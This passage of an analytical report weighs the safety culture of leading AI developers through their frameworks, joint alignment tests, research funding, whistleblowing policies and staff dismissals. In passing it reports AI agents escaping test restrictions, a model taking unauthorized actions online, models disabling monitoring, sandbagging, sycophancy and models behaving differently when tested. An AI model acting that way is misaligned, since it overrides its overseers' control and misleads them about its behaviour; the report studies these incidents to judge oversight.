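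Some frameworks list hazards without setting thresholds for them. Meta's framework mentions models copying themselves and people losing skills by relying on AI, but makes no binding commitment to assess or reduce either hazard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduced "research categories" for emerging capabilities, including sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test, and undermining safeguards. The Hugging Face breach involved hacking skill, which OpenAI's framework tracked, and agents that got around their restrictions, which the framework had only marked for study. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, had already pointed out that cyber was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment.

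### Research on risks with no threshold

Developers address some of what their frameworks leave out in other documents. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and the October 2026 version makes honesty and human agency two of its five core values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the spec. Writing down an aim takes little effort, so tests and changes to products are better evidence of a proactive safety culture.

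OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had introduced new tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance with its GPT-5.3 Instant model. Older tests scored one response in a fixed conversation. In the new ones, a simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the conversation can go wrong gradually, as a real one might over several hours. OpenAI now runs these tests before launches and publishes the scores. However, it designs the simulated users itself, and the scores don't show how often real users encounter the same failures. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager, had already sued OpenAI over his suicide when it introduced the tests, and a calculative company would probably have built something similar to reduce its legal risk.

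Developers face less legal pressure over model welfare, the question of whether AI models have interests that deserve moral consideration. Anthropic includes the subject in its fellowships for outside researchers. In August 2025, it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. No framework or law required this, and probably few customers would pay for it. But the feature affects very few conversations, so Anthropic gave up little by adding it.

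The institute extended a list of developers' safety research that Zach Stein-Perlman began. For 2023 to May 2026, the list contains 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

The list is only a rough guide to work outside the frameworks. It covers research relevant to extreme risks, including tests for dangerous capabilities that the frameworks already require, and excludes papers on hallucination, a model's invention of facts. It also doesn't account for the number of researchers. Anthropic's yearly total rose from 7 in 2023 to 20 in 2025, but if its research staff grew fourfold over the same period, its published safety work per researcher fell.

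A developer's choice of research topics can reveal more about its safety culture than the amount it publishes. OpenAI started an alignment blog in December 2025, and in one project there, researchers search real-world use for kinds of misalignment that nobody had thought to test for. This is close to Hudson's description of the proactive stage, because the researchers start without a list of hazards.

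### The 2025 joint evaluation

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results on August 27. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are general chat models, and o3 and o4-mini, which reason through a problem before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the tests would measure the models themselves.

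*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of an exercise in which the two companies tested each other's models. Anthropic's researchers put OpenAI's models in simulated situations and looked for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), attempts to preserve themselves, and willingness to help with misuse. They also tested whether the models would report wrongdoing to outsiders and whether they could undermine safety tests and human oversight. OpenAI tested whether the Claude models put a developer's instructions above a user's conflicting ones, and whether they resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. It also looked for hallucination and for scheming, the secret pursuit of a goal.

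Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including with detailed instructions for making drugs and biological weapons. An overall verdict would therefore hide o4-mini's poor result on one of the more dangerous tests. The Claude models were more cautious about misuse but regularly sycophantic, and sometimes confirmed a user's delusions. Of the six models, only o3 largely avoided sycophancy.

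ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that both companies' reasoning models resisted jailbreaks, while GPT-4.1 was more vulnerable. In OpenAI's hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and gave more wrong answers.

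Both companies published results unfavorable to their own models. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models matched or beat its own, and OpenAI reported that its reasoning models invented more answers than Claude did. OpenAI (2025) softened the effect by adding that GPT-5, which it had since launched, was substantially better on sycophancy and hallucination. Anthropic had not tested GPT-5 in this exercise.

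The evaluation does fairly well on the five questions. No rule required it, and the companies were not responding to a failure that outsiders had exposed. It took staff time and caused some embarrassment. Outsiders can try similar tests on public models, though usually with the filters on. The evaluation does worst on repetition, since both companies called it a pilot. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic revoked the special access shortly afterwards, in a dispute over terms of use. A second round would therefore depend partly on relations between the two competitors.

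An outsider can count two reports and six models, but neither company has to disclose which of its internal tests it left out, or how many. A second exchange that covered unreleased models would be stronger evidence, because a bad result could still delay a launch.

### Support for outside researchers

Outside researchers can look for faults that a developer hasn't considered, but they need money and access to models. The Future of Life Institute compiled a list of the main programs that offer such support.

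| Developer | Money and mentoring | Access to models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four-month funded fellowships; usually $1,000 in credits for using its models | Deeper access for a very few partners who test models before release |
| OpenAI | $7.5 million to the Alignment Project; $2 million for mental-health research; up to $1,000 in credits | Deeper access for trusted outside assessors |
| Google DeepMind | A fund of $5 million to $15 million a year, according to a third-party website | Possible for researchers the fund supports |
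| Meta | None found | Outside evaluators tested versions of Muse Spark before release |

Most of these figures come from the developers. The Google DeepMind figure comes from a website that lists grants, so it needs confirmation before anyone compares it with the others. Total research spending is missing for all four companies, so $7.5 million could be a serious commitment or a negligible share of the total.

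An ordinary applicant to either program can expect about $1,000 in credits. METR and Redwood used about 400 times that, or $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, to investigate the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's mental-health program received more than 1,000 applications, so if OpenAI had funded them all equally, each would have received less than $2,000. The number of projects it funded would show whether it gave a few teams enough to do proper research.

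Who chooses the projects also matters. A developer that awards its own grants can steer researchers toward questions it finds convenient. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the Alignment Project, so OpenAI's contribution can support research that OpenAI wouldn't have picked.

The largest sum, and the hardest to classify as safety work, is from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It has made an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and to technical work on "AI resilience", and in March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. The foundation didn't say how it would divide that money, so safety research could receive a lot of it or very little.

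Access to a developer's models can also mislead an assessor. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish their models' weights, so any researcher with enough hardware can study the models in depth. DeepSeek also releases copies saved partway through training. None of the three has a publication on the institute's safety list. Publishing weights helps outside researchers, but it is also how these companies distribute their products, and it is little evidence that their own staff look for safety problems.

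### Staff and computing power

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced changes to its alignment and security work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company was temporarily moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. This probably slowed work on some products.

How much Anthropic gave up by seconding 150 product engineers depends on how many it had and how long the secondment lasted, but both figures are missing. The 150 would be a quarter of its product engineers if it had 600, and a tenth if it had 1,500. Secondments are normally temporary, and this one would amount to 37.5 person-years of work if it lasted three months, or 150 if it lasted a year.

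Anthropic's transfer of engineers to security work also followed a report from outside the company. Its announcement opens with three breaches by its models and a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. Even a reactive company would send engineers to repair its security after such incidents. The transfer would be better evidence of a proactive culture if many of the engineers were still doing security work a year later, on faults that no incident had exposed.

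The number of permanent safety staff would be a more useful measure, but developers rarely publish it. The Future of Life Institute asked how many full-time technical staff were on each safety research team, and only Z.ai gave a figure, reporting more than ten people who work on immediate product safety. OpenAI named eight subteams and projects, which could mean dozens of people or hundreds. A headcount also wouldn't show whether any of the staff had the experience in older safety-critical industries that David Robinson found missing at OpenAI.

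OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research shows why an assessor shouldn't give a company credit for resources it has only announced. In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Ten months later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

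Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. Some of these people said nobody had explained how to calculate the share, so the team didn't know whether to expect equal amounts each year or most of it at the end. OpenAI hasn't published usage figures that would confirm or refute these accounts.

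Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of computing power might have been smaller than it seemed, because the phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount while the company's total grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023. The team would get 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company were using 500 units a year by the fourth year, the team would have only 1% of that year's total.

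After making the 20% promise, OpenAI estimated how much computing power monitoring uses, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports. The estimate is unrelated to the promise because that computing power runs a safeguard rather than research.

### Whether safety research serves the product

Much safety research also improves the product. Businesses prefer a model that resists jailbreaks and doesn't invent facts, so a calculative developer would fund that work even if it cared little about safety. Publishing the research can attract staff and customers. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies present their products as safer than the alternatives even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

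Safety research that benefits the company commercially is still useful to the public, but it is weaker evidence of a proactive safety culture. As with delays, the work is informative only if it costs the company more than it brings in. Most research on jailbreaks doesn't meet that condition. Work on sycophancy is more likely to, because people often enjoy flattery and some may stop using a less agreeable chatbot. OpenAI has also made its tests of how easily monitors can read a model's reasoning freely available, which helps its competitors as much as itself.

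Another reviewer argues that some of the largest harms so far come from alignment "working 'too well'", because a model that tries to please will flatter a deluded user and help a criminal. If so, research that makes models more obedient could both improve sales and increase these harms. An assessor should therefore check whether a developer's alignment research also covers cases in which the model should disappoint the user.

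### When a finding changes a decision

The panel also questioned research that finds problems without stopping them. One reviewer objected to relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, because "detection is not prevention" and because this focus draws attention away from how people use the model. The Hugging Face breach supports the objection, since OpenAI's monitors couldn't help on tests where nobody ran them. Still, a developer can't repair a fault it hasn't found. Detection is useful when it changes what the developer does, and the best evidence of that would be a plan written before the finding and a different decision made after it.

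In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model so flattering that users complained. It began restoring the previous version three days after the release. OpenAI later explained that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch, but that its measurements looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version. It had no launch test for sycophancy and promised to add one. OpenAI's behavior was reactive, since the testers' warning did not stop the launch and the company acted only after the public had noticed the problem too, but the promised test was a useful repair to the procedure.

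A less famous case from May 2026 is better evidence. OpenAI advises developers to be cautious about rewarding or penalizing a model's written reasoning during training, because the model may learn to hide its intentions. It then discovered that it had accidentally graded some written reasoning while training models it had already released. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it corrected the reward process and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the mistake, but they also have no way to check that OpenAI corrected it.

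GPT-6.1 Astra remains the most expensive example of a developer holding back a release for safety reasons. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites it as a case where the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the American and British government institutes have "materially improved the security of our systems". That may well be true, but much of their testing concerned safeguards that Anthropic's framework already required. To judge work outside the framework, an assessor would need Anthropic to name a launch, training run or budget that changed because of a finding.

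## How staff raise concerns and what happens next

Employees often notice problems at a developer before evaluations or outside researchers detect them. Responses to bad news differ greatly across the stages of Hudson's ladder, from punishing the person who brings it to changing a plan because of it. A company's reporting policy shows how staff are supposed to raise concerns. Dismissals, resignations and open letters give some evidence of how people fare when they follow that policy or bypass it, but they are much harder to interpret.

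### The route of a concern

Suppose an engineer learns that another team runs some of its security tests without monitors, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach, and she thinks this is dangerous.

An OpenAI employee who notices missing monitors would probably first raise the problem in an ordinary meeting. The Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026) recommends discussing safety concerns through normal business channels first, because judging them takes a lot of context. If nobody listens, she can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and which accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify her. Anonymity protects her less if only four people know about the missing monitors, because her managers can guess who made the report.

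Compliance then consults experts on the subject, and may pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation. The purpose is to establish whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. If the head of testing knew that the monitors were off and accepted the risk, Compliance can end the review and tell the engineer it has finished, without anyone having to ask whether the head of testing was right. The engineer would then be in much the same position as the technician whose report of a drifting gauge was logged in a database and closed.

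The engineer would get a firmer response if she alleged misconduct, which includes intentional breaches of OpenAI's safety policies. In that case OpenAI assigns an investigator, aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. After some investigations, including those into retaliation, it may also contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask how she is being treated. OpenAI therefore promises more to someone who reports a broken rule than to someone who reports a danger that no rule covers, which is a calculative order of priorities. (California's monthly updates for staff who report catastrophic risks anonymously fill part of the gap.)

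At Anthropic, the engineer would first have to decide whether the missing monitors breach the Responsible Scaling Policy, because the company's noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy covers only suspected breaches of that framework. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, noted in its analysis of an early published version that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. The engineer can file her report on an outside company's platform from any device, even after leaving Anthropic. By default, the report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. The engineer receives a password that lets her return to the report, add details and exchange messages without giving her name.

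| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the channel covers | Any good-faith concern that the company's technology could do harm, and misconduct | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| Where a report goes | Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
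| Anonymity | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through an outside platform |
| Who examines it | Compliance, with subject experts | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the reporter hears | That the review has ended; more for misconduct | Messages through the platform |

Both companies let an official who answers to management decide how far to escalate a concern. Anthropic has the stronger conflict of interest, because the officer who receives reports about the framework also runs it. The Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 addressed this by sending complaints about the officer's own conduct to members of the board.

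Anthropic's narrower scope also makes what staff can report depend on what the framework promises. When the company dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, staff could no longer report a breach of that pledge. Anthropic posted an updated reporting policy a month later, on March 24. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern doesn't depend on its framework in this way, so an employee there could report a hazard that the framework doesn't mention.

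Google DeepMind and Meta disclose less than OpenAI and Anthropic about how staff raise concerns. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI pointed to its public whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic said it had a policy but kept it private. Anthropic has since published it. Google DeepMind also took part, but Meta has no entry in the survey. Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and tell employees where to report matters such as bribery and harassment. The codes don't explain who would assess a concern about a model or what the person who raised it would be told. Californian law requires both companies to have an anonymous reporting channel, so having one doesn't show whether their safety culture is proactive.

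A policy also gives staff less protection than it seems to. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason, and AIWI points out that an internal policy usually gives them no legally enforceable rights. Staff who keep a concern inside the company can still face retaliation. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk. The figure alone can't establish that, because it depends on how many whistleblowers report internally. If 95% of them did and they accounted for 90% of the cases, internal reporting would be the safer choice.

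### Non-disparagement terms and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention the agreement itself. Those who refused would lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their pay. The practice began in 2019 or earlier and became public only because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and told Vox. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time it built human-level AI.

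OpenAI then removed the non-disparagement terms from future contracts and released most former employees from theirs. AIWI records that Anthropic also dropped such terms from its standard agreements and said it wouldn't enforce existing ones against people with safety concerns. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements had broken federal law.

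The silence of former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore not evidence that they were content. Investigators who examined Sam Altman's conduct after the board tried to remove him in November 2023 also gave employees still at the company no confidential way to share what they knew, according to a Washington Post report cited by Transformer. Without one, the investigators could hear only from people willing to be identified.

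In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (text in VentureBeat). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar staff from criticizing them over risks, and to create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

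OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial, and it had set up an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' charges thin, but acknowledged that their agreements may have kept them from saying more.

By 2026, companies had met the letter's requests only in part. Concerns raised through OpenAI's Integrity Line go to Compliance, which decides whether to tell the board. Staff may go to regulators, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first, which is a real protection. They may not give confidential information to the press or to a research group such as METR, except in the limited circumstances in which EU law protects public disclosure. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

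### Staff departures and staff letters in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations, and had doubted that the company could keep teenagers out of it. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders can't determine why she was dismissed, since opposing a product doesn't rule out mistreating a colleague, and a company can act suspiciously quickly even on a true complaint.

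In February, two researchers publicly resigned within days of each other. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic after constantly feeling "pressures to set aside what matters most", and that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was adding ads to ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig doubted that it would continue to keep those promises. She objected to the business model, so a count that combined her objection with warnings about dangerous tests would be hard to interpret.

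The largest protest came in July, after the Hugging Face breach, when staff at several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the American government to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, counted 1,386 signatures, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone working at the leading developers.

Executives later adopted some of the letter's language. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised to let outside evaluators in, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Outsiders can check whether the companies admit evaluators, but adopting the letter's language doesn't by itself show that the executives changed their minds.

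Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He accused the leading developers of "gaming with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that he didn't want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself. Amodei largely agreed about the danger, writing that same month that the risks were too great to keep up the current pace. But he disagreed about what to do, since Anthropic went on building such AI.

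Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about how Anthropic handles concerns. He complained about the race between companies, which no compliance officer could have resolved. A resignation is stronger evidence if the employee had asked for something the company could have done, such as adding a missing monitor or delaying a launch.

In *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, Pragya recounts a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak security and poor monitoring of tests before agents escaped from those tests. Pragya takes this as a sign that OpenAI listens, but it shows only that employees were willing to speak up. If executives heard the warnings and left the tests poorly monitored, they behaved like the managers of Westrum's bureaucratic organization.

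On November 24, Axios reported on staff fears about developers' unreleased models. Employees who talk to a reporter about an unreleased model take a risk they could have avoided with a working internal channel, so it matters whether they first raised their fears internally and what response they got.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. The three, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, all worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their review of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had helped investigate the breach.

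The case began in September, when an article described leaked details of a new design in GPT-6 Astra that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who had written the review. Security staff called them in and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, the officers saw that some of the three had used Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Greenblatt and had set those chats to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

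The researchers gave their side in posts on X and in the NPR story *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ, 2026). Korbak wrote that the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and that he had never shared the company's intellectual property. The stated reason for firing Wang was that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* describes a letter in which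 the three denied being the source of the article and wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and executives.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It spoke of a "significant breach of trust", according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), and has repeatedly denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, preserve the ability to monitor models, and let its researchers talk openly with the rest of the field.

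The company's account is plausible. A leading model's design is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Anthropic also excludes model architectures from what its employees may share with METR. OpenAI's reporting policy, published nine months earlier, lists improper system access and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. If the researchers leaked a design, almost any company would have dismissed them, whatever its safety culture, so the dismissals would be very weak evidence about that culture (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

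But OpenAI has published no evidence of a leak, and the researchers say they received no written account of what they had done. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* compares this with the case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him he was fired for sharing a brainstorming document with three outside researchers, which he considered harmless. He believes the real reason was that he had taken security concerns to the board. The explanation made OpenAI look worse, which may be one reason it said less in 2026. Privacy and the risk of a lawsuit are other possible reasons.

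Even if all three broke the rules, OpenAI might have treated a less outspoken person more leniently. Its response to similar breaches in the past would help show whether this is true. If colleagues who had never criticized the company received only a warning for using Signal or opening the wrong inbox, the dismissals look like retaliation, but if those colleagues also lost their jobs, OpenAI's account is much stronger.

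The dismissals damage internal reporting whatever OpenAI's motive was. Employees who don't know which rule a colleague broke will avoid anything that resembles what the colleague did, including honest conversations with evaluators. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Publishing a rule would take little effort and would remove some of the fear, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

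*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats also took up the case, asking Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers. Their attention gives OpenAI a reason to treat its next internal critic well, so good treatment would be weaker evidence of a proactive culture.

### David Robinson's essay

Two days after OpenAI announced the dismissals, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He concluded that OpenAI's safety documents weren't enough.

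He argues that OpenAI has succeeded by trial and error, which the company calls "iterative deployment". It releases a system, looks for problems and then improves its guardrails. He writes that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable (quoted from TechCrunch in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He concludes that developers now need "something much closer to perfection the first time" (quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*).

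His main evidence is the Hugging Face breach. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds a later incident in which a kill switch failed to stop an agent. He also points out that the latest models may recognize a test and behave well during it, which would make a good score weak evidence of how they behave in use. He blames habits of mind more than bad intentions. He says his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but that they have succeeded through extreme confidence and start out optimistic that they can solve problems as they arise.

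The word "guarantees" is a slight exaggeration for any one launch but holds over many. Suppose each launch has a 5% chance of a serious failure that nobody foresaw. The chance of at least one such failure in 12 launches is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} \approx 46\%$$

If each launch has a 1% chance of failure, the overall chance falls to about 11%. Better preparation helps a lot, but a company that keeps launching will eventually have a failure at either rate. The same is true of airlines. The disagreement is about whether the failures stay small enough to learn from.

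A defender of iterative deployment can reply that aviation and nuclear power also learned from their accidents, as American aviation did from Flight 514. Releasing a weak model shows its developer how people misuse it while the harm is limited, and a company that waited for perfection would have to guess. Robinson answers that an industry can learn from a crash only because the crash ends. He argues that an irreversible loss of control over an AI system would do more harm than any single meltdown, and nobody would get a second attempt. Both sides can agree that trial and error was reasonable for early chatbots, but they disagree about whether it is still reasonable for agents that can break into other companies.

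Robinson wants AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and he says they need new science to ensure that more capable models make safe choices when nobody is watching. He would like the companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error doesn't lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how -- but other people do", he writes. He knew of no colleague from aviation safety, but that proves little about a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI could settle the point by publishing how many of its staff have worked in aviation or nuclear safety and what authority they have.

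Such experts would help most with ordinary engineering, such as isolating test environments and deciding who responds to an alarm. Their methods would carry over less well to the models themselves. Redundancy works when the layers fail independently, but a model, unlike a reactor, might try to disable its own safeguards. OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems during a task. Robinson acknowledges this difficulty in his second change, which calls for science that doesn't yet exist in any industry.

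OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behavior earlier in training. In a statement in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the company added that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. Its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week supports the claim about holding back models. But OpenAI listed safeguards without addressing Robinson's complaint about the attitude with which people use them, or his point about expertise.

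Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson, called him principled and pragmatic and took his departure as a sign that the problem was too deep to solve from the inside. The three dismissed researchers described OpenAI more favorably in their letter the following week. They wrote that, until their dismissal, people there could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outsiders, and that this was part of what made the company special. Both accounts can be true, because a company can tolerate open disagreement and still launch too quickly.

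Tom's Hardware reads the essay as a description of a reactive company. The phrase "improving its guardrails in response" fits that reading, but the company Robinson describes also looks for problems, whereas a purely reactive company waits for them. It has a framework, a group that reviews launches and a safety report for each model, all of which belong to the calculative stage. OpenAI is best described as a company with calculative systems whose safeguards improve mostly in reaction to problems. Of Robinson's remedies, redundancy and careful planning would make OpenAI a more thorough calculative organization, while humility resembles the chronic unease that Hudson recommends to companies at higher stages.

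According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson also thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but found this next to impossible at the speed the company was moving. His case shows a limit of the formal channel. If he had reported that OpenAI's whole approach was wrong, Compliance could have closed the review after confirming that the right executives had chosen that approach.

### How to read dissent and silence

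On September 11, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Twenty days later, OpenAI announced that he no longer worked there. Until then, his post was fair evidence that the company tolerated critics. Whether it still is depends on why he was dismissed, which is disputed.

Public dissent is ambiguous because it depends on three things at once:

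$$\text{public critics} = \text{staff with a concern} \times \text{share left dissatisfied} \times \text{share willing to speak out}$$

Suppose two developers each have 200 employees with a serious concern. The first resolves 90% of the concerns internally, and half of the 20 employees left dissatisfied feel free to speak publicly, so it has 10 public critics. The second satisfies only half of its worried employees and frightens most of the rest. Only 10% of the remaining 100 speak out, so it also has 10 public critics. If it frightened them more and that share fell to 1%, it would have one public critic and look like the better employer.

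Leaks are slightly more informative than open letters, because someone who gives documents to a reporter anonymously probably expected trouble for saying the same thing openly. That expectation may be wrong, though, and some people leak for revenge or to win an argument about strategy. Signing a letter with 1,385 others takes less courage than resigning, so a large number of signatures shows that a worry is common but not that anyone has tried to raise it through the company's own channel.

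Staff silence is also hard to interpret. When OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, former employees criticized the company while current ones, according to thezvi, did not comment. They may have been afraid, a lawyer may have told them to say nothing, or they may have known facts that justified the dismissals and kept quiet out of respect for their former colleagues. If a developer's staff never complain in public, the reason could be excellent managers or strict contracts, and outsiders can't tell which from the lack of scandals.

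Developers already hold most of the facts that would help distinguish between these readings. In 2025, a coalition of whistleblowing organizations asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies and figures on how they had handled reports. To interpret such figures, readers need both the number of reports and the share that changed a decision. A company that acted on eight of 10 reports has a higher rate than one that acted on 20 of 200, but the second company changed more decisions, and its staff evidently report doubts as well as certainties. A rate close to 100% could mean that people report only when they can already prove their case.

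The share of reports made anonymously would also help show how afraid staff are to raise concerns. If it rises after a dismissal while the total number of reports stays the same, staff have probably become more afraid. If the total also falls, some staff have stopped reporting, and only a confidential survey could reach them.

The best check on a company's promise not to retaliate is what later happens to the careers of people who raise concerns. Small differences in departure rates are weak evidence. If 50 people used the channel and 10 left within two years, compared with 15% of similar colleagues, the difference could easily be chance, since seven or eight departures would be expected anyway. Unhappy people are also more likely both to complain and to leave, however the company treats them. Dismissals and promotions are more revealing than total departures because the company decides on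 them. When colleagues see that people who once reported an awkward fault now run teams, that probably encourages further reports more than any wording in the policy.

It would help to know whether each public critic first used an internal channel, how long the answer took and what it was. If the critic got a prompt, reasoned refusal and still disagreed, that suggests a fairly healthy company, even if the press coverage is terrible. Months of silence before the critic went to a reporter would be much stronger evidence that the channel doesn't work. The developer can show which of these happened without naming anyone by publishing the dates and the outcome.

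## How external ratings judge safety culture

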